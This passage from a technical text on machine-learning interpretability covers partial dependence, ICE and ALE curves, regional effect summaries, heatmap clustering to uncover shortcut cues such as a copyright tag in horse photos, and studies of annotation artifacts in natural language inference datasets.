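3. Run the model on the altered cases and average its outputs.
4. Repeat for a grid of other ages and join up the averages.

In symbols, the height of the curve for feature $j$ at the value $v$ is

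$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

where $f$ is the model's output (a classifier's score, for example) and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the other features of case $i$. For a linear model the curve is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient. For an additive model it is the feature's own curve, apart from a vertical shift.

The procedure can separate the earlier cues A and B, which a student couldn't do. The partial dependence curve rises from 0 to 4 for A and is flat for B. The curves differ only because the program runs the teacher on inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

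### Opposite slopes that cancel

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated a case in which the average is misleading. The outcome is

$$Y=0.2X_1-5X_2+10X_2\,\mathbf 1[X_3\ge 0]+\text{noise}$$

with three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The slope on $X_2$ is −5 when $X_3$ is negative and +5 otherwise. They generated 1,000 cases and fitted a model made of many small decision trees.

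Moving $X_2$ from −1 to 1 raises the expected outcome by 10 when $X_3\ge0$, which holds in about half the cases, and lowers it by 10 in the rest. If $p$ is the share of cases with $X_3\ge0$, the average slope is $-5+10p$, which is zero when $p$ is one half, so the plot for the fitted model was almost flat. In a random sample, $p$ is rarely exactly one half. If 520 of 1,000 cases had $X_3\ge0$, the average slope would be 0.2, the same as for $X_1$. The two features would then look equally unimportant, although a change in $X_2$ affects any single case 25 times as much as the same change in $X_1$.

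The curve for $X_3$ is flat too, because raising $X_3$ past zero changes the outcome by $10X_2$, which is as often negative as positive. A linear or additive student would also miss both features, but the analyst would see from its R-squared of only about 0.002 that something was wrong. A partial dependence plot has no fidelity score from which the analyst could see this.

Goldstein and colleagues draw a separate curve for every case before averaging. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots $f(v,x_{i,-j})$ for one case $i$ as $v$ varies, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In the simulation, the curves for $X_2$ form a large X, with about half rising and half falling. If the curves are parallel, the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, and the average curve describes that effect for every case.

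Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to start from the same point. They colour the curves by the value of a second feature to look for the cause of a difference. Here, colouring by $X_3$ would separate the rising lines from the falling ones, but an analyst with 50 features might have to try many of them before finding the right one.

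Their data from a trial of treatments for depression show the same problem. The data cover 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. A tree-based model used the treatment and 37 other facts about each patient to predict the patient's score on a standard depression scale after 15 weeks. On average, switching treatment did not change the predicted score. For individual patients, switching from therapy to paroxetine changed it by −3 to +3 points, a range that Goldstein and colleagues call highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

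These are effects in the model, and they may not be effects in patients. A flexible model can easily find spurious differences among 156 people, and this one had an R-squared of only about 0.40 even on the data used to fit it. Goldstein and colleagues therefore devised a visual test:

1. Fit a model in which treatment has the same effect on everyone.
2. Simulate new outcomes by shuffling the signs of that model's errors and adding them back to its predictions.
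3. Refit the original kind of model to the simulated outcomes and draw its ICE curves.
4. Repeat until there are 19 such plots, then hide the real plot among them.

A viewer who is guessing has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. Goldstein and colleagues considered their real plot clearly identifiable, but the test is fair only if the viewer hasn't seen it before.

### Predictions for impossible inputs

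Any patient in the trial could have received either treatment, so switching the treatment produced a realistic patient. With many other features, changing the value can produce an unrealistic case. To draw the curve for weight in a model of health risks, a program sets everyone's weight to 40 kilograms, including people who are two metres tall. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy status makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant.

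The model had no similar cases to learn from, so its output for these inputs depends on how the learning method extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 cases with two features that have a correlation of 0.9. The outcome equals $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. Hardly any of the training cases have a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$. For such an input, some of a forest's trees use the average outcome of cases where both features are low, and others use the average outcome of cases where both are high. The forest's prediction is a mixture of the two, so $x_2$ seems to matter. Neural networks trained on different samples from the same source gave inconsistent outputs in the regions without data.

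Hooker and Mentch argue that the plots mislead when features are correlated and the model is flexible, and that neither condition is enough alone. They proved that the partial dependence curve of a linear model fitted by least squares has the correct slope whatever the correlations. Importance scores based on shuffling, like the one Fisher and colleagues used for COMPAS, have the same weakness in flexible models. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the later version of the paper, states in its subtitle that measuring a variable's importance requires at least one more model.

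Whether the curve for $x_2$ is wrong depends on what the analyst wants to know. The forest does respond to $x_2$ in the empty regions, so the curve accurately describes the forest's reliance on $x_2$ there. But it is a poor guide to the forest's behaviour on cases that actually occur, and it is wrong as evidence about the outcome.

High accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) trained neural networks on two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that were nearly equal in every case, with an outcome equal to $x_1+x_2^2$ plus noise. The networks' cross-validated R-squared was between 0.965 and 0.975, about as high as the noise allowed, yet many of the partial dependence curves from 50 repetitions were too inaccurate to be useful. Cross-validation tests a model on held-out cases from the same dataset,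 so it can't detect errors on inputs that the dataset doesn't contain.

ICE curves can help an analyst spot extrapolation if each one has a dot at the case's actual value. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicted the quality of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, predicted quality fell as pH rose, then began to rise. There were no dots on the rising part, so no low-alcohol wine in the plot had such a high pH. Goldstein and colleagues think the network probably carried the rise over from the trend among stronger wines.

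### Small steps between nearby cases

One fix is to average only realistic cases, so that the curve's value at 40 kilograms comes from people who weigh about that much. The curve would then mix the effects of weight, height and age, because these people also tend to be shorter and younger than average.

Apley's solution, which he later published with Zhu, is to average changes in the output instead of the output itself. An accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for weight works as follows:

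1. Divide the range of weights into intervals with roughly equal numbers of people.
2. For each person, run the model twice, with their weight at the top and at the bottom of their own interval, and subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lightest interval to the heaviest, then shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

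Before the final shift, the height at $v$ is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{k(v)}\frac1{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{interval }k}\big[f(z_k,\,x_{i,-j})-f(z_{k-1},\,x_{i,-j})\big]$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people in it, and $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$. A two-metre person now enters the calculation only at weights close to their own. Because each subtraction compares a person with themselves, the direct effect of height cancels. With $f=x_1+x_2^2$, for example, the $x_2^2$ disappears and the difference is exactly $z_k-z_{k-1}$. In Apley's 50 repetitions, the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

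ALE curves also take less computation. They need two model runs per case, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 grid points needs 50. On census data about the incomes of 30,162 people, each ALE curve took about nine seconds and each partial dependence curve about nine minutes. The two kinds of curve were nearly identical, so the choice between them doesn't always affect the conclusions.

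Opposite effects can also cancel in ALE. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, every interval of $X_2$ contains cases with slopes of −5 and +5, so the ALE curve is about as flat as the partial dependence curve. ALE also has no direct equivalent of ICE curves to show these opposite slopes, because each case contributes only the change in prediction across its own interval.

When features are correlated and also interact, the ALE curve can even have a shape that describes nobody. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with a positive correlation $\rho$. For any single case, the output is a straight line in $x_1$ with slope $x_2$. Among cases with $x_1$ near $z$, the average slope is $\rho z$, and adding up these slopes gives the curve

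$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,(x_1^2-1)$$

which is U-shaped. (Apley's paper omits the ½, apparently by mistake.) The partial dependence curve for the same model is flat. Apley says it is unclear which of the two is more meaningful, and that people shouldn't interpret either without looking at the interaction.

The steps also need to be small. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which introduces a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals for each continuous feature. Few people have extreme values, so the outermost intervals can be wide, and moving someone across one may still produce an unrealistic case. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricted designs for ALE plots as one of three ways to reduce or eliminate extrapolation. No method is yet ideal for correlated features. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated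 Local Effects* (2025), importance measures that ignore the correlations often give very different results from those that respect them, and both kinds have serious shortcomings.

### Splitting the data into regions

A single average curve for the whole dataset can hide opposite effects, but drawing a curve for every case gives too much detail for a summary. A regional summary divides the dataset into a few groups and draws an average curve for each. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) choose the groups with a procedure much like the one used to grow a decision tree.

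Their method, GADGET, starts by measuring how much the feature's effect varies between cases. For a region $A$ and feature $j$, the variation is

$$R_j(A)=\sum_{v}\sum_{i\in A}\big(h_i(v)-\bar h_A(v)\big)^2$$

where $h_i(v)$ is the effect for case $i$ at the value $v$, and $\bar h_A(v)$ is the average effect in the region. With partial dependence, $h_i$ is the ICE curve minus its own mean, so that only differences in shape count. With ALE, it is the case's slope within its interval. The program tries every way to split the region in two at some value of some feature, and keeps the split that leaves the least variation, summed over all the features of interest. It then splits the resulting regions in the same way until further splits gain little.

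Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on an example much like Goldstein and colleagues', in which the slope on $X_1$ is +3 or −3 depending on the sign of $X_3$. They trained a neural network on 500 cases. GADGET made one split, at $X_3=-0.003$, which separated the flat average curve into one rising and one falling line. Unlike a plot of ICE curves, the split also identifies $X_3$ as the feature responsible for the difference.

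Real datasets were less tidy:

| Model explained | Features used for splitting | Regions | Variation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, simulated data | $X_3$ | 2 | 99% |
| Random forest, hourly bike rentals | Working day or not | 2 | 88% |
| Classifier trained on COMPAS scores | Age, then prior offences | 4 | 86% |
| Random forest, spam emails | Chosen from 12 features | 5 | 67% |

For the bike rentals, a single curve for the hour of the day combined two opposite patterns. On working days, predicted rentals peaked at rush hour and dropped in the middle of the day, while on other days the pattern was reversed. When Herbinger and colleagues also allowed splits on temperature, the program divided the working days again and removed a further 15% of the variation in the effect of the hour. A city planner might want a third curve for this split, but someone checking that the model had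 learned about commuting probably wouldn't.

Herbinger and colleagues proved that enough splits on the right features can reduce the remaining variation to zero, but by then there may be too many regions for the result to serve as a summary. With the spam filter, they first narrowed 57 features to 12 that seemed to interact, and they describe this as reducing the number of plots from 57 to 12. But 12 features in five regions make 60 curves, and a third of the variation remains within the regions. Some of the other 45 features may also affect the score, in much the same way for every email, and a full account of the filter would need their curves too.

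The regions also depend on which curve is used. In a simulation whose true relationship had five regions, the version of GADGET based on partial dependence typically found five in a boosted-tree model, while the ALE version typically found seven and once found 15. ALE did better when features were strongly correlated. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simple simulation 30 times with a correlation of 0.9 between the two interacting features. For neural networks, the partial dependence version first split on the wrong feature 30% of the time, and the ALE version never did. At correlations of 0.7 or less, both always split first on the right one.

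The COMPAS example is relevant to the dispute over race, although it describes a classifier that Herbinger and colleagues trained on ProPublica's data, not COMPAS itself. On average, the classifier predicted a slightly higher risk for African American defendants than for white ones. The regional curves showed a larger gap among defendants over 32 with many prior offences and among younger ones with few, but little gap among older defendants with few prior offences or younger ones with many.

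Part of this pattern may come from measuring effects as probabilities. In ProPublica's logistic regression, for instance, the race coefficient is the same for everyone, but its effect on the probability of a higher score depends on the defendant's prior offences. When a probability is already close to 0 or 1, no cue can push it much further in that direction. A regional summary of the regression's probabilities could split defendants into groups with different race effects, while a summary of its log-odds would show the same effect for everyone.

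## Horse photographs: grouping local explanations to find a hidden cue

A regional summary needs features that people can name, such as age or temperature. The features of a photograph are pixels, and a curve for a single pixel would be useless because a horse can appear anywhere in the frame. An analyst can instead make a local explanation of every prediction and sort the explanations into groups. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced this method and applied it to a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching his trainer's reactions.)

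The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a popular benchmark with 9,963 images and 20 object classes. About a fifth of the horse images had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they came from the same online collection. Researchers used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags. The test images had them too, so the classifier's test results did not reveal the problem.

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that describes the edges and textures in small patches of an image and passes the descriptions to a linear model. It describes the whole image and seven parts of it separately, so the linear model can give a texture extra weight when it appears in a particular part. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this location-dependent weighting encouraged the shortcut. They compared the classifier with a deep neural network trained first on the much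 larger ImageNet collection and then on PASCAL images.

When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These edits are direct evidence that the Fisher vector model relies on the tag, but the researchers show them only on example images and don't report how often such edits changed the label.

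Across the test set, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did not. This comparison is weaker evidence, because tagged photographs might be easier for other reasons. For instance, both models did better on horses photographed with hurdles, even though explanations of the network's predictions highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees rather than the hurdle.

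### How a relevance heatmap is made

The local explanations were heatmaps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class's score among the pixels. A neural network computes the score in layers of units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below. The method works backwards:

1. Start with the score for "horse", say 6.
2. Divide it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If two units contributed 4 and 2, they receive relevances of 4 and 2.
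3. Divide each unit's relevance in the same way. If three quarters of the first unit's signal came from the bottom-left corner, that corner receives 3 of its 4 points.
4. Continue down to the pixels, then colour each pixel by its total.

In symbols, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. The pixel relevances add up to the original score. Negative relevance counts against the class. For example, boats often received negative relevance for the class "boat" from the Fisher vector model, because they hid the water that it relied on.

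As with integrated gradients, a region's share of the score doesn't necessarily equal the effect of removing that region. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) therefore tested the Fisher vector heatmaps in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier study of the same two models. They scrambled image regions one after another, and the score fell faster when they started with the most relevant regions than when they chose regions at random.

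The heatmaps also showed differences that the test results did not show. The table gives each model's average precision, which measures how well its scores rank images of a class above other images (100% is perfect).

| Class | Fisher vector model | Deep network | Main evidence in Fisher vector heatmaps | Main evidence in network heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag, hurdles | Horse and rider |
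| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water | Boat |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | Aircraft and plain sky | Aircraft |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool texture, grass | Outline of the sheep |

The models were almost equally good at ranking horse images, so someone comparing their results would have had little reason to investigate that class.

### Sorting the heatmaps into clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method spectral relevance analysis. For one class at a time, it works as follows:

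1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. (Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.)
3. Build a graph in which each heatmap is linked to the few others most like it, about five if there are 200 heatmaps. Set $w_{ij}=1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the graph's Laplacian, $L=D-W$, where $W$ is the table of links and $D$ is a diagonal table with the number of links each heatmap has. Then find the eigenvalues of $L$ and put them in increasing order.
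5. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the suggested number of clusters.
6. Assign each heatmap to a cluster using the eigenvectors that belong to those small eigenvalues.
7. Inspect the images and heatmaps in each cluster.

The eigenvalues can count clusters because of a property of the Laplacian. If each heatmap $i$ gets a number $y_i$, then

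$$y^{\top}Ly=\frac12\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2$$

which is zero only when linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the graph consists of separate pieces, each piece can have its own number, and $L$ has one zero eigenvalue per piece. In real data a few links usually connect the pieces, so the eigenvalues are small instead of zero.

Suppose there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between B and C changes them to about 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10, and the large gap after the second still indicates two clusters. (Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled $L$ to allow for differences in the number of links, but the principle is the same.)

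The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The researchers identified four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The network's heatmaps and the photographs themselves each formed a single cluster, so the tag stood out only in the Fisher vector model's explanations.

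Two of the four clusters involve the same tag, so a cluster doesn't always correspond to a separate cue. The tag was probably split across two clusters because the grid compares positions and shapes, which differ between upright and wide photographs. A person still has to work out what the members of each cluster have in common, although Lapuschkin and colleagues say the method summarises the classifier's strategies without human interaction.

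### What an average heatmap leaves out

Averaging all the heatmaps of a class would be simpler, but it can't distinguish a cue that matters a lot in a few images from one that matters a little in all of them. If the bottom-left corner receives 60% of the relevance in a fifth of the images and none in the rest, the average is 12%, the same as if it received 12% in every image. Average-effect curves hide differences between cases in the same way. Clustering the heatmaps would put the tagged images in their own group.

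The Fisher vector model's average horse heatmap still showed relevance along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, because the tag was always in roughly the same place. Someone who knew about the tag could recognise it there, but someone who didn't might think the model was responding to grass. Cues that appear in different places are even harder to identify from an average. A network may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow, but the average heatmap for ships shows only that the middle of the picture matters.

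### A shortcut that inspection had missed

The horse clusters aren't strong evidence that the method can discover new shortcuts, because the researchers had already found the tag by looking through heatmaps. The aeroplane class is a better test, because they had inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong with aeroplanes. The eigenvalues suggested several distinct clusters for this class, and in one of them the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders of the image.

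The cause was how the researchers had prepared the images. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded each rectangular photograph into a square by copying its edge pixels. In photographs of aircraft in flight, this usually added smooth bands of blue.

To check that the network relied on the bands, they filled the space in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the photograph to a square did. On photographs of other things, sky-blue bands raised the aeroplane score, more so for about 3,800 wide photographs, with bands at the top and bottom, than for about 900 upright ones, with bands at the sides. Although the network still relied mainly on the aircraft, these tests are stronger evidence than the edits to a few horse pictures because they cover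 the whole test set.

### Cues without a fixed place

A heatmap shows where a cue lies but not what it is. If it highlights a horse's flank, the classifier may be responding to the flank's colour, texture or outline. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that overlapping cues, such as a background texture and a colour cast over the whole image, are especially hard to tell apart.

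Clustering can help if the analyst uses relevance from a deeper layer, where separate groups of units often respond to colour and shape. Delzer and Bender illustrate clustering with a dataset of handwritten digits in which half the zeros were red and all other digits were white. The explanations for the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros that the classifier recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

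The method did less well on harder datasets. Delzer and Bender used it to find groups of images with and without a misleading cue, in training sets of 800 images where the smallest groups had only eight. They report that it performed poorly with such severe imbalance and with complex cues. For example, a classifier of blond hair could use the person's gender as a shortcut, but gender shows in many features of a face, so the heatmaps don't form clear groups.

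Comparing heatmaps cell by cell also works poorly if the same cue appears in different places. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies* (2025) warps heatmaps of brain scans to a standard brain template before clustering them, so that a given cell corresponds to the same part of the brain for every patient, but photographs of horses have no such template.

A cue also has to be present in the images under study for heatmaps to reveal it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to use an artificial patch. Heatmaps of images without the patch couldn't reveal this, so the researchers traced predictions back to pixels in the training images.

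### Planted cues that nobody mentioned

Spotting a tag in a heatmap is easier for someone who already suspects it is there. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people who don't suspect a hidden cue. They trained classifiers to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

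They first checked whether a classifier relied on the cue. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, and counted how many it then reassigned to the marked class. They called a classifier defective if it reassigned more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods based on gradients, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

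| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective classifier, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal classifier, tag present: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag absent: similarity between the two classifiers' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

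The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but also, to a fair extent, when it didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the classifier with the tag removed, but it doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row and similar results that the heatmaps don't reveal a tag that nobody suspects. For three of the methods, that row is less discouraging than they suggest, because scores below 0.4 mean the two classifiers' maps looked rather different even without the tag. But an analyst usually has only one classifier, and an odd-looking map of an untagged hand doesn't indicate that hospital tags are the problem. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) studies the same question but holds that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

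Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had heard about possible misleading cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the user supplies through example images. The median ratings of defective classifiers were:

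| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but only those who had TCAV and knew about the possible cues tended to reject the defective classifier. TCAV alone can't reveal an unsuspected cue, because someone has to think of testing it.

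These experiments didn't include relevance propagation or clustering. Spectral relevance analysis processes the whole dataset, so it avoids the problem of depending on someone to choose a tagged image. But it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, and a blurred background might not form a compact pattern. Adebayo and colleagues similarly expect a method that clusters pieces of images to find a tag but not a blur.

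### Describing the cue in words

Someone still has to recognise what the highlighted regions have in common. In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated much of this step for sound:

1. Divide a clip into segments of a tenth of a second.
2. Score each segment's importance much as LIME scores words, but silence segments instead of deleting words and fit a random forest instead of a linear model.
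3. Keep the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest.
4. Have six audio-language models describe what remains.
5. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class and have it list five recurring concepts that distinguish the class.
6. Keep the concepts that appear for at least three of the six.

They tested this on classifiers of five kinds of sound. In each test, one kind, the target, always came during training with a companion sound, such as applause with laughter. The table shows how well the classifiers recognised the target with and without its companion. The score averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier got right, so guessing gives about 0.5.

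| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four drops were statistically significant, and the method clearly named three of the four shortcuts. It described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound", though someone could listen to the clips to identify it. It found no clock concept for the dog classifier, which had apparently not learned to use clocks.

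The target clips with and without the companion sound are different recordings, so this comparison doesn't quite isolate the sound's effect, although Bolaños and colleagues say it does. A bird classifier trained without wind also scored higher on windy clips (0.845) than on the others (0.762), so the windy clips may simply be easier. That could explain nearly half of the drop for birds. For applause, the bias seems to go in the opposite direction. A classifier trained without laughter scored lower on clips with it (0.801) than on clips without it (0.899), so the drop of 0.075 may understate the shortcut's effect.

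The descriptions can also be wrong. The audio-language models described some applause as an explosion and some dog noises as sneezing. Requiring the models to agree removes some errors, but it did not remove these two.

Recent methods for images look for cues among the features inside a network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced predictions for seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, including "freight car", which the network associated with graffiti. Removing the internal feature for the misleading cue made the network rely on it less, with little loss of accuracy. Because the study started from images that contained a known shortcut, this is better evidence that the method can locate and remove a known cue than that it can discover an unknown one.

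*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) aims to find shortcuts without human annotation. It maps the connections between concepts throughout a network, then looks for concepts that the network uses for a class but that rarely accompany that class in unbiased data. Its examples are shortcuts for "freight car" and "hummingbird". The mapping requires access to the network's internals, whereas the audio method only requires running the classifier.

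## Language inference: cues in the data and cues the model uses

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts, which researchers have studied closely in natural language inference. In this task, the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis, then labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise might be that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. This entails that at least three people are on the dock and contradicts the claim that she isn't taking money for her sticks. The claim that she sells them to support her family is neutral.

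### Clues in the hypotheses

Two standard datasets for this task are SNLI and the more varied MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses by reading a premise and making up one sentence for each label, and a quick way to contradict a premise is to negate it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test pairs correctly and 52% to 54% of MNLI's, while always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Negative words such as "never", "no" and "nothing" were associated with contradiction. But no single word was enough to identify many labels. None of the five words most indicative of contradiction in MNLI appeared in more than 8% of the contradictions.

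Newer datasets still contain such clues. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, guessing the label from the number of shared words was right 54% of the time, and 40% of the time on a filtered, harder version.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared how well full models did on pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. In MNLI, one leading model scored 88% on the first group and 64% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. But the second group may be harder for other reasons, and a model doesn't necessarily rely on a clue that correlates with the true label.

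Srikanth and Rudinger made this objection and tested it in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise, but not the hypothesis, to change the correct label. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was right on 73% of the new pairs, against 16% for the word-counting model. They describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. RoBERTa therefore uses the premise, though it could still rely on the hypothesis as well. When *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) replaced every premise with "Something is happening", RoBERTa still scored 23 points higher on hypotheses with clues than on those without.

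### HANS, a test for word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected a cue that involves both sentences. A model could do well by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. They counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data that fit this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. They used templates to write 30,000 new pairs, called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). In half of them, this rule or one of two narrower versions gives the wrong answer.

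| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Pair where the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

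BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. HANS counts contradiction and neutral as one answer, so random guessing would get half the pairs right. Scores this far below half mean that BERT was systematically making the same mistake. Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they did about equally well on both kinds of pair (75% and 77%).

BERT's design seems to let it do well on HANS, since its accuracy there rose to nearly 100% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. Performance also varies between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%. A finding that a model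 relies on a cue may therefore hold for one copy and not for another with a similar test score.

### How UNMASK searches for cues

HANS can test only for cues that somebody already suspects. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search and the test. The search works as follows:

1. Show a language model, GPT-4o, 40 training pairs at a time without their labels. Ask for up to five surface patterns, each with a line of computer code that returns true or false for any pair.
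2. Remove duplicates, and have a second language model check that each piece of code matches its description.
3. Run the surviving code on 5,000 training pairs, with equal numbers for each label.
4. Keep the patterns that go with a label.

The code defines each cue exactly. For example, "Negation in the hypothesis" is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "never", "no", "not" and "didn't". For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the second step.

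Step 4 uses a contingency table for each cue and label. The published rates for the negation cue correspond to roughly these counts in the 1,500 pairs held out for checking:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 158 | 139 |
| No negation | 342 | 861 |

With negation, the odds of contradiction are 158 to 139, or about 1.14. Without it, they are 342 to 861, or about 0.40. The odds ratio compares the two:

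$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{158/139}{342/861}\approx 2.86$$

A value of 1 would mean no association. (Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction attributes the 2.86 to the word "never" alone, but it belongs to the whole list of 21 words.)

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a table this lopsided if the cue and the label were unrelated. With the row and column totals fixed, the probability that exactly $a$ of the 297 pairs with negation are contradictions is

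$$P(a)=\frac{\binom{500}{a}\binom{1000}{297-a}}{\binom{1500}{297}}$$

About 99 would be typical. Adding up $P(a)$ from 158 upwards gives less than one in a billion.

With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck even if no cue went with any label. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

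$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

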